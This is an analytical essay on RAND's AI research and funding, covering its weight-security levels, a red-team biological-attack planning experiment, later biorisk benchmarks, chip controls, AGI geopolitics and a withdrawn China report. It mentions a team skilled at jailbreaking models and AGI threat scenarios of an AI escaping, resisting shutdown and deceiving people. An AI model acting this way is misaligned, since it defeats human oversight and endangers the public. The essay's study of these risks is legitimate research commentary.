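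RAND attributes the funding to "gifts from RAND supporters" and does not name them. It also thanks Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, among the people who helped with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking. It does not mention his connection to the foundation, which was paying for much of RAND's work on AI, and few readers would have known about it. One co-author, Dan Lahav, had a commercial interest as well, though RAND did give his affiliation. He heads an AI security company, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, and the company could gain customers if AI developers spend more on security.

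### Who uses the levels, and what followed

RAND wanted companies and officials to have shared terms for discussing security. Several AI companies had published policies that tied safety measures to a model's abilities, but outsiders could not easily tell what "strong security" meant in them. With numbered levels, a regulator or customer can at least ask which attackers a company expects to keep out. The answer is harder to check because companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their defenses.

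The largest developers already knew, without RAND's research, that weights were valuable. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI explained that it keeps control of its weights by giving outsiders access to its best models over the internet. Nevo told VentureBeat that he worried less about then-current models than about those that might exist within two years.

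In July 2026 RAND extended the framework to what it calls algorithmic insights, the know-how that makes AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) lists 44 methods of attack and proposes five more security levels. Insights are harder to protect than weights because an employee can give one away in a few lines of code or a short conversation. The paper's main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people know a complete insight. At the top two levels, a company might need isolated buildings, intensive background checks, limits on travel and remote work, and years of preparation, perhaps with the government's help. Many AI researchers would probably refuse to work under these conditions.

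The lower levels are much less demanding. RAND says most leading developers "might already be implementing" the practices these levels call for. That is a guess about common practice, and a company could follow those practices without having read either report.

The security research is a poor test of RAND's independence, because nearly everyone with a stake in it wanted AI models kept secure. Open Philanthropy feared that dangerous models would spread, the Pentagon did not want rivals to get them, and the companies had commercial reasons to protect their own models.

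### Fifteen plans for a biological attack

RAND's biological research is a better test of its independence, because the results could have contradicted the donor's fears. The results could also have embarrassed Alstott, who told the Senate in September 2023 that AI models could already help people cause pandemics. At the time, researchers in the part of RAND he oversaw were in the middle of an experiment on much the same question.

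A preliminary report in 2023 established only that language models could produce worrying text. It left the practical effect to future research, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*. The full results came out in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), which examined whether a model gives an attacker anything useful that the internet does not.

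RAND organized 12 teams of three people, who played attackers in one of four scenarios. The attackers were a doomsday cult in one scenario and a private military company in another. Three teams worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023, which RAND did not identify. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone who knew biology and someone who knew language models.

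Three more teams with less balanced skills joined the exercise. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. The third was very good at getting language models to ignore their safeguards. Altogether, 45 researchers took part, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. They could have worked up to 3,600 hours in total.

Eight experts, four judging the biology and four the operation, then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave provisional scores and then met for two days. For each plan, the expert with the lowest score explained their score first, followed by the expert with the highest. The experts then gave their final scores. RAND multiplied the biological and operational scores and took the square root, so a plan with 9 for its operation and 1 for its biology would get a 3, where an ordinary average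 would give it a 5. This makes sense because an attack with unworkable biology will fail however good the rest of the plan is.

| Team | Plans | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 |
| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 |
| Operational experience, model A | 1 | 2.12 |
| Operational experience, model B | 1 | 1.25 |
| Language-model experts, model B | 1 | 5.24 |

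Among the 12 main teams, those with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than those without one. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time (p = 0.64). None of the 15 plans was close to good enough to carry out.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Its reported statistics imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the true effect of having a model could plausibly have been anywhere from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.8. A gain of 0.8 would matter, though a typical plan would still have serious flaws.

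The teams' comments help explain the result. Model A refused many questions, and its users went back to Google. Model B answered more readily, but its answers came in small pieces and needed checking, which took time. Mouton and colleagues also found that the models' most troubling answers generally repeated information already easy to find online.

The language-model experts wrote the best plan, but mostly by reading the academic literature carefully. Only four experts scored it, and it was left out of the two-day discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The two teams with operational experience came last and third from last. Differences between people seem to have mattered much more than access to a model.

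Mouton and colleagues point out that biological attacks are rare and usually fail. A database covering 50 years of terrorism records 209,706 attacks, of which 36 were biological, and the median death toll of those 36 was zero. They give the biological share as 0.0001 percent, but it is about 0.017 percent. The error does not affect their argument, but RAND's review, which included three peer reviewers and several managers, missed it.

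The money came from gifts and RAND's operating income. RAND did not name the donors, but Open Philanthropy was very likely one of them, since its first discretionary gift had arrived in April 2023. Guest, the third author, was an AI policy fellow at RAND.

### How others received the result

RAND published the results on its website and devoted a newsletter to them, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). In the accompanying press release, quoted by Walsh (2024) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, RAND went further than the report and said that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by people outside governments. Walsh thought this was probably an overstatement, because the teams had only written plans. He also thought that the same differences in scores might have been statistically significant in a larger experiment, and that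 RAND should have named the models so that others could compare them.

He is right about the press release. The report is more careful, since it limits its conclusion to models from the summer of 2023 and recommends monitoring later ones. But more people read press releases than reports, and an official who had read only the press release could easily have stopped worrying too soon.

OpenAI reached a conclusion similar to RAND's in its own experiment at about the same time, finding that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Walsh notes that some critics disputed the statistics, because the benefit would have been statistically significant without one correction. Also in January 2024, a commission on biotechnology set up by Congress found that language models did not significantly increase the risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) quotes the commission and largely agrees. It adds that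 an attacker who has the information must still make, test and release the weapon.

### More alarming studies of newer models

In June 2025, two other RAND researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion about newer models. In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that developers' safety tests had underestimated the danger. Those tests often assume that making a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge, meaning hands-on skill that is hard to put into words. Brent and McKelvey doubted this, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011 without formal training. They argued that a model could put much of what an attacker needs into words.

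Brent and McKelvey then tested three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reported that each one gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from DNA that anyone can buy. They supported better tests, but warned that it might already be too late for such tests to do much good. They published the final version through RAND on December 31, 2025. According to RAND's slightly calmer summary, better tests might reduce the risk, and broader measures may also be necessary.

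This evidence is much weaker than the title suggests. Brent and McKelvey judged the accuracy of the instructions, but nobody tried to follow them in a laboratory, and no comparison group used only the internet. Making explosives is also chemistry, so a patient amateur does not have to keep living cells healthy for weeks. RAND published the paper in its "expert insights" series, which presents perspectives on policy, while the 2024 experiment was a full research report. An official who saw both on the same website might not notice the difference.

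The best evidence on tacit knowledge came from outside RAND. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory and randomly gave some of them language models. They registered their analysis plan before seeing the results, and independent judges decided who had succeeded. The models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks. The researchers estimated that a model made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

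The trial is evidence against Brent and McKelvey's view, at least for beginners, because the novices had newer models than theirs and still struggled. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that a model could help a trained biologist, who already has the manual skill and may lack only one piece of information. Hong and colleagues also tested models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are much better. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that only physical experiments like this one are likely to settle the matter, because question-based tests cannot measure the practical obstacles that skeptics point to. But such trials are slow and expensive, so their results tend to describe models that people have already stopped using.

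### Tests without a laboratory

Much of RAND's work since then has been on tests that are cheap enough to repeat whenever a new model comes out. One obstacle is that people have to grade the answers. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried using a language model as the grader in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. They found that models could give relevant instructions for common laboratory procedures, but the researchers were not yet sure how accurate the automatic grader was.

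Another obstacle is that models get too good for the tests. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. They found that many existing questions no longer separated models because every model answered them correctly. Recent models had improved most on the remaining hard questions, which experts also think are the most relevant to real danger. This result is less comforting than the one from 2024, though it still depends on those experts being right about which questions matter.

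Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, looked at a newer worry. Biologists use specialized software to design proteins or predict how a virus might change, and a beginner would normally find it hard to operate. A language model that can run programs by itself might do it for them. In June 2026 the researchers reported on seven models, in two parts:

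- They asked which tool suits a given job. Many models scored around 80 percent when the question simply described a function, but all of them did worse when they had to work out the right tool from a realistic scenario.
- They had the models operate two of the tools on simple tasks. The models often succeeded, but few did so every time. They tended to fail because they mishandled data or made errors when working on their own.

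Giving a model more biological detail did not reliably improve its performance. This is mildly reassuring because it means even an expert might struggle to predict what to tell a model to get good results.

The leading closed models, whose weights are secret, often refused tasks that involved something dangerous, or an outside filter stopped them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer cannot supervise how people use it. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefense newsletter, reported that an open-weight model, GLM-5.1, had done best at RAND's tasks. Closed models lose marks for refusing, so this does not prove that GLM-5.1 knows more biology, but an attacker would care only about which model helps.

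That August, RAND published a plan for preventing AI-enabled attacks. Its nine measures include managing access to dangerous information, making materials harder to get and looking for early signs of misuse. Most would also help against attackers who do not use AI. Steph Guerra, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that AI was advancing very fast in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

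### Canary and its route to governments

Canary, RAND's joint program with METR, combines much of this testing, with RAND working on misuse and METR on autonomy. To study misuse, testers can compare what people achieve with and without a model, or measure what the model knows. They study autonomy by giving a system a long task and observing how far it gets without help.

RAND quotes Matheny as saying that Canary is the first project to apply the institute's methods to leading AI systems that are still in development. RAND cannot do this without the cooperation of the companies developing them. Walsh had raised the problem in 2024. A company that pays for its own tests has an obvious conflict of interest, and foundation funding for a nonprofit such as RAND avoids that conflict but does not give the nonprofit access to unreleased models.

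METR has gained more access to AI companies' models than RAND has. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and these companies have given it access to their models at no charge. METR takes donations and does not depend on company fees, but a company that disliked its findings could make its work harder by withdrawing that access.

The study of biological tools is the clearest example of research RAND has published with Canary's money. The study's funding note lists seven donors who gave through the Audacious Project, including Coefficient Giving, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Jaan Tallinn. This is much better than the anonymous "supporters" of 2024, because readers can now consider who paid for the study when they judge it. RAND adds that its donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations."

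Open Philanthropy notes that British and American government institutes used METR's tasks to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. METR also belongs to a consortium run by NIST, works with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office.

RAND relies more on meetings and publications. Alongside the 2025 AI summit in Paris, it and another nonprofit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, held a workshop for about 25 experts from government, industry and research, which RAND describes in *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), which two RAND researchers wrote with outside scientists and which first appeared in Nature, had already called for faster government action on testing. The article opens with tests of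 GPT-4o at Los Alamos, one of the government's own federally funded centers, so officials could also learn about the subject from sources other than RAND.

The Audacious Project also credits Canary with testing leading models for OpenAI and Anthropic and with research that made government risk assessments possible. These claims are probably true in broad terms, but the Audacious Project makes them on a page promoting a project it funds, and it does not name a government decision that would have been different without Canary.

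### Did the money affect the findings?

RAND published and publicized the January 2024 experiment, although its results gave no support to Open Philanthropy's fear of AI-made pandemics and weakened Alstott's testimony. Mouton and colleagues thank both Alstott and Matheny for their support. If donors controlled RAND's conclusions, they might have wanted to suppress this study.

People whose views were close to the donor's were also open about the negative result. The person who posted *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability* on the effective altruism movement's forum wanted to "boost this negative result" because they had shared earlier claims about the danger in the movement's newsletter.

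This is good evidence that RAND's researchers could report what they found, but it was not a very hard test. Open Philanthropy was mainly worried about future models, so it could accept that those of 2023 were harmless without changing any important view. Mouton and colleagues also concluded that models should continue to be tested, which Open Philanthropy would have wanted to fund whatever they found. It would be a harder test if RAND concluded that the whole danger was exaggerated and that governments should spend their money on something else.

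The later work offers some evidence that RAND did not enforce a single line. Within two years it published one study that found no measurable danger and another that found a serious one, by different researchers using different methods. Lee and colleagues reported mixed results in 2026, including several that weaken the case for alarm. But outsiders can see only what RAND publishes. If a manager lost interest in a study because the early results were dull, or a researcher softened a sentence with the next gift in mind, no funding note would show it.

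None of this shows whether RAND set its research agenda independently. Mouton and colleagues thank Matheny for emphasizing the importance of research on AI and biological risks, so the push for this subject came at least partly from the man Open Philanthropy had trusted with its money. He had thought the subject important long before the gifts, and many biologists would agree with him.

Open Philanthropy also paid for many of the tests that others use. In November 2023 it invited proposals for new ways of measuring what AI agents can do, and government institutes have since used several of the tests it funded. In a later call, it asked specifically for tests relevant to global catastrophic risks, meaning those that could threaten billions of people, and warned that such tests were not on track to play the role people expected of them. When one funder pays for both the tests and some of the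 institutes that interpret them, officials will end up with much better measurements of the dangers that funder worries about than of other dangers.

RAND's biological studies measure how much a model helps an attacker, or develop ways to measure it. They were not designed to compare AI with other sources of biological danger, such as accidents in laboratories that study dangerous viruses. An official with a fixed budget would want to know which source is more likely to start the next pandemic.

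## 2023–2026: research on China and on artificial general intelligence

RAND's biological research was mostly an attempt to measure a danger, while its work on China and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, deals more directly with what governments should do. A government that fears an AI catastrophe could race to build the technology first, deter rivals from building it, make an agreement with China, or slow down. Because many of RAND's government clients spend their careers on rivalry with other countries, RAND might study racing and deterrence more readily than agreement and delay. Open Philanthropy would then have gained access to government but received a narrower set of answers.

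### Chips that need a license

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, under rules that Ben Buchanan helped design while on loan to the White House. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, and American companies design the best ones, so a country that cannot buy them has to use fewer or worse chips.

A ban also stops harmless sales, and it has no effect on a chip that a smuggler has already moved. In a January 2024 working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND looked at building controls into the chips themselves. They described two designs:

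- With offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid license, which the regulator issues for that particular chip. The owner can load the license without connecting to the internet. When it runs out, the owner needs another, and the regulator can refuse if the chip has turned up in the wrong country.
- With a fixed set, a chip can exchange data at full speed only with a small group of other chips. The owner can run models or train small ones, but cannot easily combine thousands of chips to train a large one.

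Either design would let American companies sell chips that they would otherwise have to withhold. But buyers can take the chips apart, and a government laboratory with enough time and money might well defeat the lock. Chips already sold don't have one. Foreign customers may also refuse to buy hardware that the US government can switch off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading chip designer, over alleged security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia answered that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them.

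The evidence on whether the export controls work is mixed. Many people concluded that they had failed when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia designed to stay within the 2022 limits and could sell to China until the Commerce Department tightened the rules in October 2023. The episode mainly showed that the first limits were too loose. Lennart Heim, a RAND specialist in computing power, argued that controls take years to have their full effect, and that they restrict how widely China can use AI more than whether it can train one good model. The controls also give Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from domestic chipmakers, which could eventually make the controls useless. Any estimate of their effect depends heavily on assumptions about how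 China would have done without them.

RAND's ideas have had little visible effect on policy. The Commerce Department had already asked the public in October 2023 for technical ways to exempt some chips from the controls, and Kulp and colleagues used the wording of that request in their subtitle. In 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to report their approximate location, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the same idea. Tracking a chip's location is a much weaker control than limiting what the chip can do, and other think tanks had also proposed location tracking.

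The immediate use of this research is to keep China behind in a contest over AI, but it could also support an international agreement to limit the training of large models. Countries that signed one would need some way to check on each other, and a chip that cannot join a large cluster would help with that.

### Five problems without a policy

RAND began a research initiative on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023. Its guiding question, according to Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, is how the US government should respond. Jim Mitre, who then led RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, presented some of the early results to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee in March 2025. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, drew on a paper he had written with Joel Predd the month before. The problems are:

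- "Wonder weapons". Whoever gets AGI first might suddenly gain a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack so complete that the enemy cannot hit back.
- Shifts in power. AGI could change what wins wars, for example by favoring large numbers of weapons over precise ones. Mitre thought that adopting a technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it.
- Dangerous amateurs. AGI could act as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step of making a weapon.
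- Systems that act on their own. An AGI might escape onto the internet, pursue aims its makers did not intend, and resist attempts to turn it off.
- Instability. Countries racing for AGI might misjudge one another and start a war, even if the technology turns out to be less powerful than they feared.

Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could do the work of a million top programmers on demand. He did not answer the question, but offered the five problems as a way to judge the next National Defense Strategy. He did not weigh any of the four options (racing, deterrence, agreement with China or slowing down).

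Trying to solve one of these problems can worsen others. A country that rushes to get a wonder weapon first will probably increase instability and leave itself less time to keep its systems under control. Mitre did not rank the problems by importance, so a senator who already wanted to race could treat the first as the most important. But Mitre also told a subcommittee on military cybersecurity that machines might escape human control, and he described the race itself as a danger. Open Philanthropy had a similar worry about arms races when it funded CSET.

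### Could AI kill everyone?

In spring 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led by the physical scientist Michael Vermeer. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that the team began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people seemed too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. The researchers then tried to disprove it by examining three scenarios: nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet.

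Nuclear war came closest to confirming the hypothesis. Even if an AI set off all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the blasts, fallout and resulting winter would probably leave survivors, because there are not enough weapons to ruin all the farmland. The researchers were more worried about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave about 800,000 alive. To cause extinction, an AI would then have to find them or prevent them from rebuilding, which the researchers could not rule out.

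Ordinary climate change would probably leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred million tons of them, less than the weight of plastic that people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to arrange for the gases to be produced without anyone stopping it.

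ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of important physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to get people to help while hiding what it was doing
- the ability to keep running after they were gone

The researchers concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about but possible. Press coverage mostly reported the more reassuring part of this finding. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) said AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity by itself but could still do great damage.

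The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, objected that RAND had concentrated on the wrong step. It argued that if people permanently lost control of an AI, the AI would not need to kill everyone at once. It could take as long as it liked, ordering some people to kill others or having a few of them build weapons under false pretenses. This is a good objection to the reassuring headlines, since a count of warheads is little help in judging the threat from an AI that already governs the world. But the objection assumes the hardest part, that an AI could take and keep such control, and two of the abilities on RAND's list concern exactly that. It also raises a possibility the study leaves aside, that humanity could survive but permanently lose control of its future, which most people would call a catastrophe.

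Vermeer opposed shutting down AI research because he thought its benefits too large to give up for an uncertain and unlikely danger. He favored research on AI safety, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics. Of RAND's main AGI studies, only Vermeer's has a lead author who publicly rejected a halt, but his position does not follow from the study, which did not estimate what would be lost by halting or slowing AI research. The researchers also did not compare racing, deterrence and an agreement with China.

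### Sabotage, stability and riding it out

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a country that tried to dominate the world with AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, much as a country that launches nuclear weapons can expect retaliation. RAND might have welcomed the idea, given its history in nuclear deterrence.

Its researchers were skeptical of the proposal, which *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examined. A later essay on the RAND initiative's Substack, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, rejects sabotage as a foundation for peace and recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. It notes that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared being overtaken. A government could also easily mistake a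 large but ordinary training run for a bid to rule the world, whereas a nuclear launch is hard to mistake for anything else.

Several other papers look for ways to keep the peace while both countries continue to develop AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection that RAND produced with the University of Pennsylvania on how the race might affect stability. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of moves by the United States and China and looks for conditions under which they would cooperate. In its newsletter, RAND has compared the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country may speed up because it fears the other will, although both would prefer that neither did.

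The dilemma depends partly on what leaders believe the first country to reach AGI would gain. RAND has tested this in "Day After AGI" exercises, in which people play the president's senior security advisers and recommend a response to a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players who believed the first country would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive responses. A role-playing exercise cannot predict what a real president would do, but the finding suggests that think tanks could make a crisis more dangerous just by persuading officials that such an advantage exists, even if that is wrong.

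Another group of papers is about preparation:

- Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, urged the government to plan for an AI-driven crisis before one arrives.
- Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, reported on four runs of a crisis exercise called Robot Insurgency.
- Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, proposed neither winning the race nor slowing it. They would make the country better able to survive whatever comes, partly by preparing to counter new enemy weapons.
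- Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argued that a country that handles accidents and misuse well will come out ahead in the long run.
- Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, drew lessons from 26 games about severe economic disruption.

Sytsma's games partly address the complaint that RAND's donor-funded work ignores ordinary people's concerns, since more people fear losing a job to a machine than fear a robot insurgency.

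### Seven strategies for superintelligence

RAND's widest survey of the options came out on September 15, 2026. The paper concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and how the United States could "secure geopolitical advantage" on an uncertain path to it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, summarizes seven possible strategies. Which one is best depends on five uncertainties:

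- how close AI is to becoming too dangerous to be worth its benefits
- whether people and superintelligent systems could live together stably
- whether countries can cooperate to hold back
- whether one country can gain a decisive lead
- whether anyone can suppress another country's AI program

The right-hand column of the table applies these uncertainties to each strategy.

| Strategy | What the United States would do | When it makes sense |
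|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead development and suppress others | One country can gain and keep a decisive lead |
| Co-development | Lead a group of countries, including China, that builds safe superintelligence with shared computing power and oversight | Countries can cooperate, and people can live with superintelligence |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, outside evaluation, incident reports and the ability to recover | People can live with superintelligence |
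| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable global halt above set thresholds | Danger is close, and countries can cooperate |
| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and stop foreign programs, destroying them if necessary | Danger is close, and suppression works |
| Continuity of society | Build scattered, self-sustaining settlements that could survive an AI attack | Everything else has failed |
| Acceleration | Let markets and rapid development produce safety along the way | Danger is distant, or delay is worse |

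The seven cover racing, deterrence, agreement with China and a halt, which is a wide range for an adviser to the Pentagon. Under two of them, the United States would stop its own leading companies. RAND clearly allows its researchers to write about restraint.

The researchers recommend "Freedom of Action" instead of choosing one of the seven paths. The government would spend money now so that the country can still take any of them later. It would invest in AI safety, watch developments at home and abroad, build technology for verifying agreements, modernize its security agencies and prepare emergency plans. This is reasonable advice given how little anyone knows about the five uncertainties, and almost any official could accept some of it.

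But a moratorium gets harder as more companies and countries learn to build dangerous systems, while acceleration remains available. Delay therefore favors acceleration if leading developers continue at full speed while the government prepares. Some preparations may also undermine others. If security agencies use AI to gain a military edge, for example, China would have more reason to distrust an offer of joint development. Clark thought the country's strategy already resembled acceleration, and compared it to spending everything on a faster engine and nothing on seatbelts or brakes. He agreed with the paper that spending was needed, though as a founder of a leading AI company he is not a neutral judge of how fast the industry should go.

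RAND's list does not include slowing AI development without halting it as a separate strategy. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan by forecasters outside RAND, would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Countries would be able to destroy each other's computing power if someone broke the agreement. The plan combines parts of RAND's co-development, moratorium and deterrence strategies. RAND's seven strategies are also all for the United States, so China and everyone else appear mainly as partners or targets.

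The stated goal includes both American advantage and humanity's survival "with agency", and the two can conflict. Shared control of superintelligence, for example, might make everyone safer but end the United States' lead. *The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic 2026), another RAND paper, examined this tension using the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between reasons that apply to everyone, such as the badness of suffering, and reasons that come from a particular role, such as an official's duty to the country. An adviser to Washington will have both kinds. Effective altruists generally give much more weight to the first kind, and it is to RAND's credit that one of its researchers could examine the problem in print.

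### The China report that RAND withdrew

On October 14, 2025, RAND published a report on how the United States and China could keep their rivalry from turning into war. The date comes from a Chinese-language blog post, *兰德公司报告释放战略信号* (2025; roughly, "RAND Report Sends a Strategic Signal"). RAND promoted the report in its policy newsletter and then took the report down, all within a couple of days, according to the Indian news site The Wire.

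In *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry*, Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain (2025) described Chinese behavior as hostile and predatory and said that the United States had to keep deterring aggression. They doubted that the two countries could end their rivalry, and looked for limited arrangements that might last three to five years at a time. They had asked pairs of American and Chinese scholars to work on Taiwan, the South China Sea, and science and technology.

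Their general proposals included trusted contacts between senior officials, better procedures for handling crises, limits on cyberattacks and acceptance of each other's nuclear deterrent. They wanted the United States to reject the idea of total victory and accept the legitimacy of the Chinese Communist Party. On Taiwan, they suggested that the United States could say it neither supports independence nor opposes peaceful unification, and could use its influence to restrain Taiwan from upsetting the status quo. This advice came at an awkward time, because in February 2025 the State Department had removed from its website a line saying that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence.

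Mazarr and colleagues proposed that the United States and China formalize the agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, and that they restrain the use of AI in peacetime cyberattacks. They also proposed that each country warn the other that interference with its domestic data centers or chip factories would bring an immediate and proportional response. This is nearly the opposite of keeping the peace by threatening sabotage. As a bolder step for later, they suggested that the two countries study together how people might lose control of an AI system and how to prevent it. This last proposal treats AI as a shared danger and is very close to Open Philanthropy's original concern.

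RAND's only published explanation for withdrawing *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025) is a notice on the report's web page: "This document has been withdrawn for further review." The notice was still there on July 28, 2026, more than nine months after the report's publication. RAND has not said who asked for the review, what was wrong, or whether the report will return. Copies circulate on other websites, but an official can no longer cite the report as RAND's current research.

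Critics disagreed more about the report than about its disappearance. The Wire interpreted the report as a call for peaceful coexistence from the leading think tank of the American military establishment, and used the word "allegedly" about RAND's explanation. The Chinese-language blog post suggested the report might guide President Trump's China policy. The Japan Times (2025) said online commentators had exaggerated and the report did not mark a fundamental shift in American thinking. Improve the News (2025), a site that presents rival interpretations side by side, included the view that RAND had underestimated the threat from China's growing economic and military power.

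There is no public evidence that anyone in government complained, but the timing raises the suspicion that someone powerful objected. RAND gets most of its income from federal agencies, and the passages on Taiwan and the Communist Party could easily have angered officials or members of Congress. It is also possible that an expert found serious mistakes in the part of the report that criticizes how other scholars translate and interpret Chinese documents, or that a participant objected to how the report used his or her work.

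Open Philanthropy is unlikely to have been responsible. Peter Richards, a longtime supporter who sits on the advisory board of Global and Emerging Risks, paid for the study, and RAND's national security division carried it out. Open Philanthropy would probably have liked the study's proposals on AI.

RAND does not seem to have punished the people involved. Michael Mazarr, the report's lead author, published another RAND paper the next month, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025), which compared six possible AI strategies. Matan Chorev, one of the report's two named peer reviewers, later became head of Global and Emerging Risks. RAND also does not seem to have banned work on cooperation with China in general, since it kept publishing on the subject, including Root's paper.

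The withdrawal still makes RAND look less independent. The report had passed peer review, and RAND had recommended it in its newsletter. If RAND found errors, it could have said so with little embarrassment. Because it gave no reason, a researcher who wants to recommend concessions to China has to guess what would get a report withdrawn, and may decide to write about something else. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2026). By then, talking to China about AI was official policy, and RAND was still reviewing its report, which recommended more such talks.

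### Whether the security frame narrows the answers

Critics of the national security approach say that it turns a shared danger into a contest. If an AI system escapes human control, it will not matter much which country built it. But advisers who present AI mainly as a question of American advantage, these critics argue, encourage officials to fear losing the race more than they fear the technology. Officials may then cut corners on safety, and China may do the same in response.

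Defenders reply that officials act on threats they recognize. A senator on the Armed Services Committee may ignore a philosopher who talks about the long-term future, but will listen to a former Pentagon official who says an AI race could start a war. National security can also be a reason not to race. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* makes that case without appealing to altruism, and calls the vision of permanent American supremacy a mirage.

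A rough count helps here. The table sorts 20 RAND works, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, by the policy or purpose that each mainly concerns. They are a convenience sample of RAND's work on AGI, superintelligence and competition with China over AI, and a small part of everything it publishes on AI. Besides the works already described, the sample includes:

- a report in which RAND researchers sketched who might govern AGI and how that could change the balance of power
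- RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, which argues that the country should concentrate on spreading useful AI through its economy rather than sprinting to AGI
- a wargame about AI in a future war with China and a study of how quickly each country spreads new technology, both listed on RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*

| Main subject | Number | Works |
|---|---|---|
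| Preparing for crises, accidents and disruption | 6 | Chorev and Predd; Frelinger and Mueller; Jackson; Sytsma; two reports on crisis exercises |
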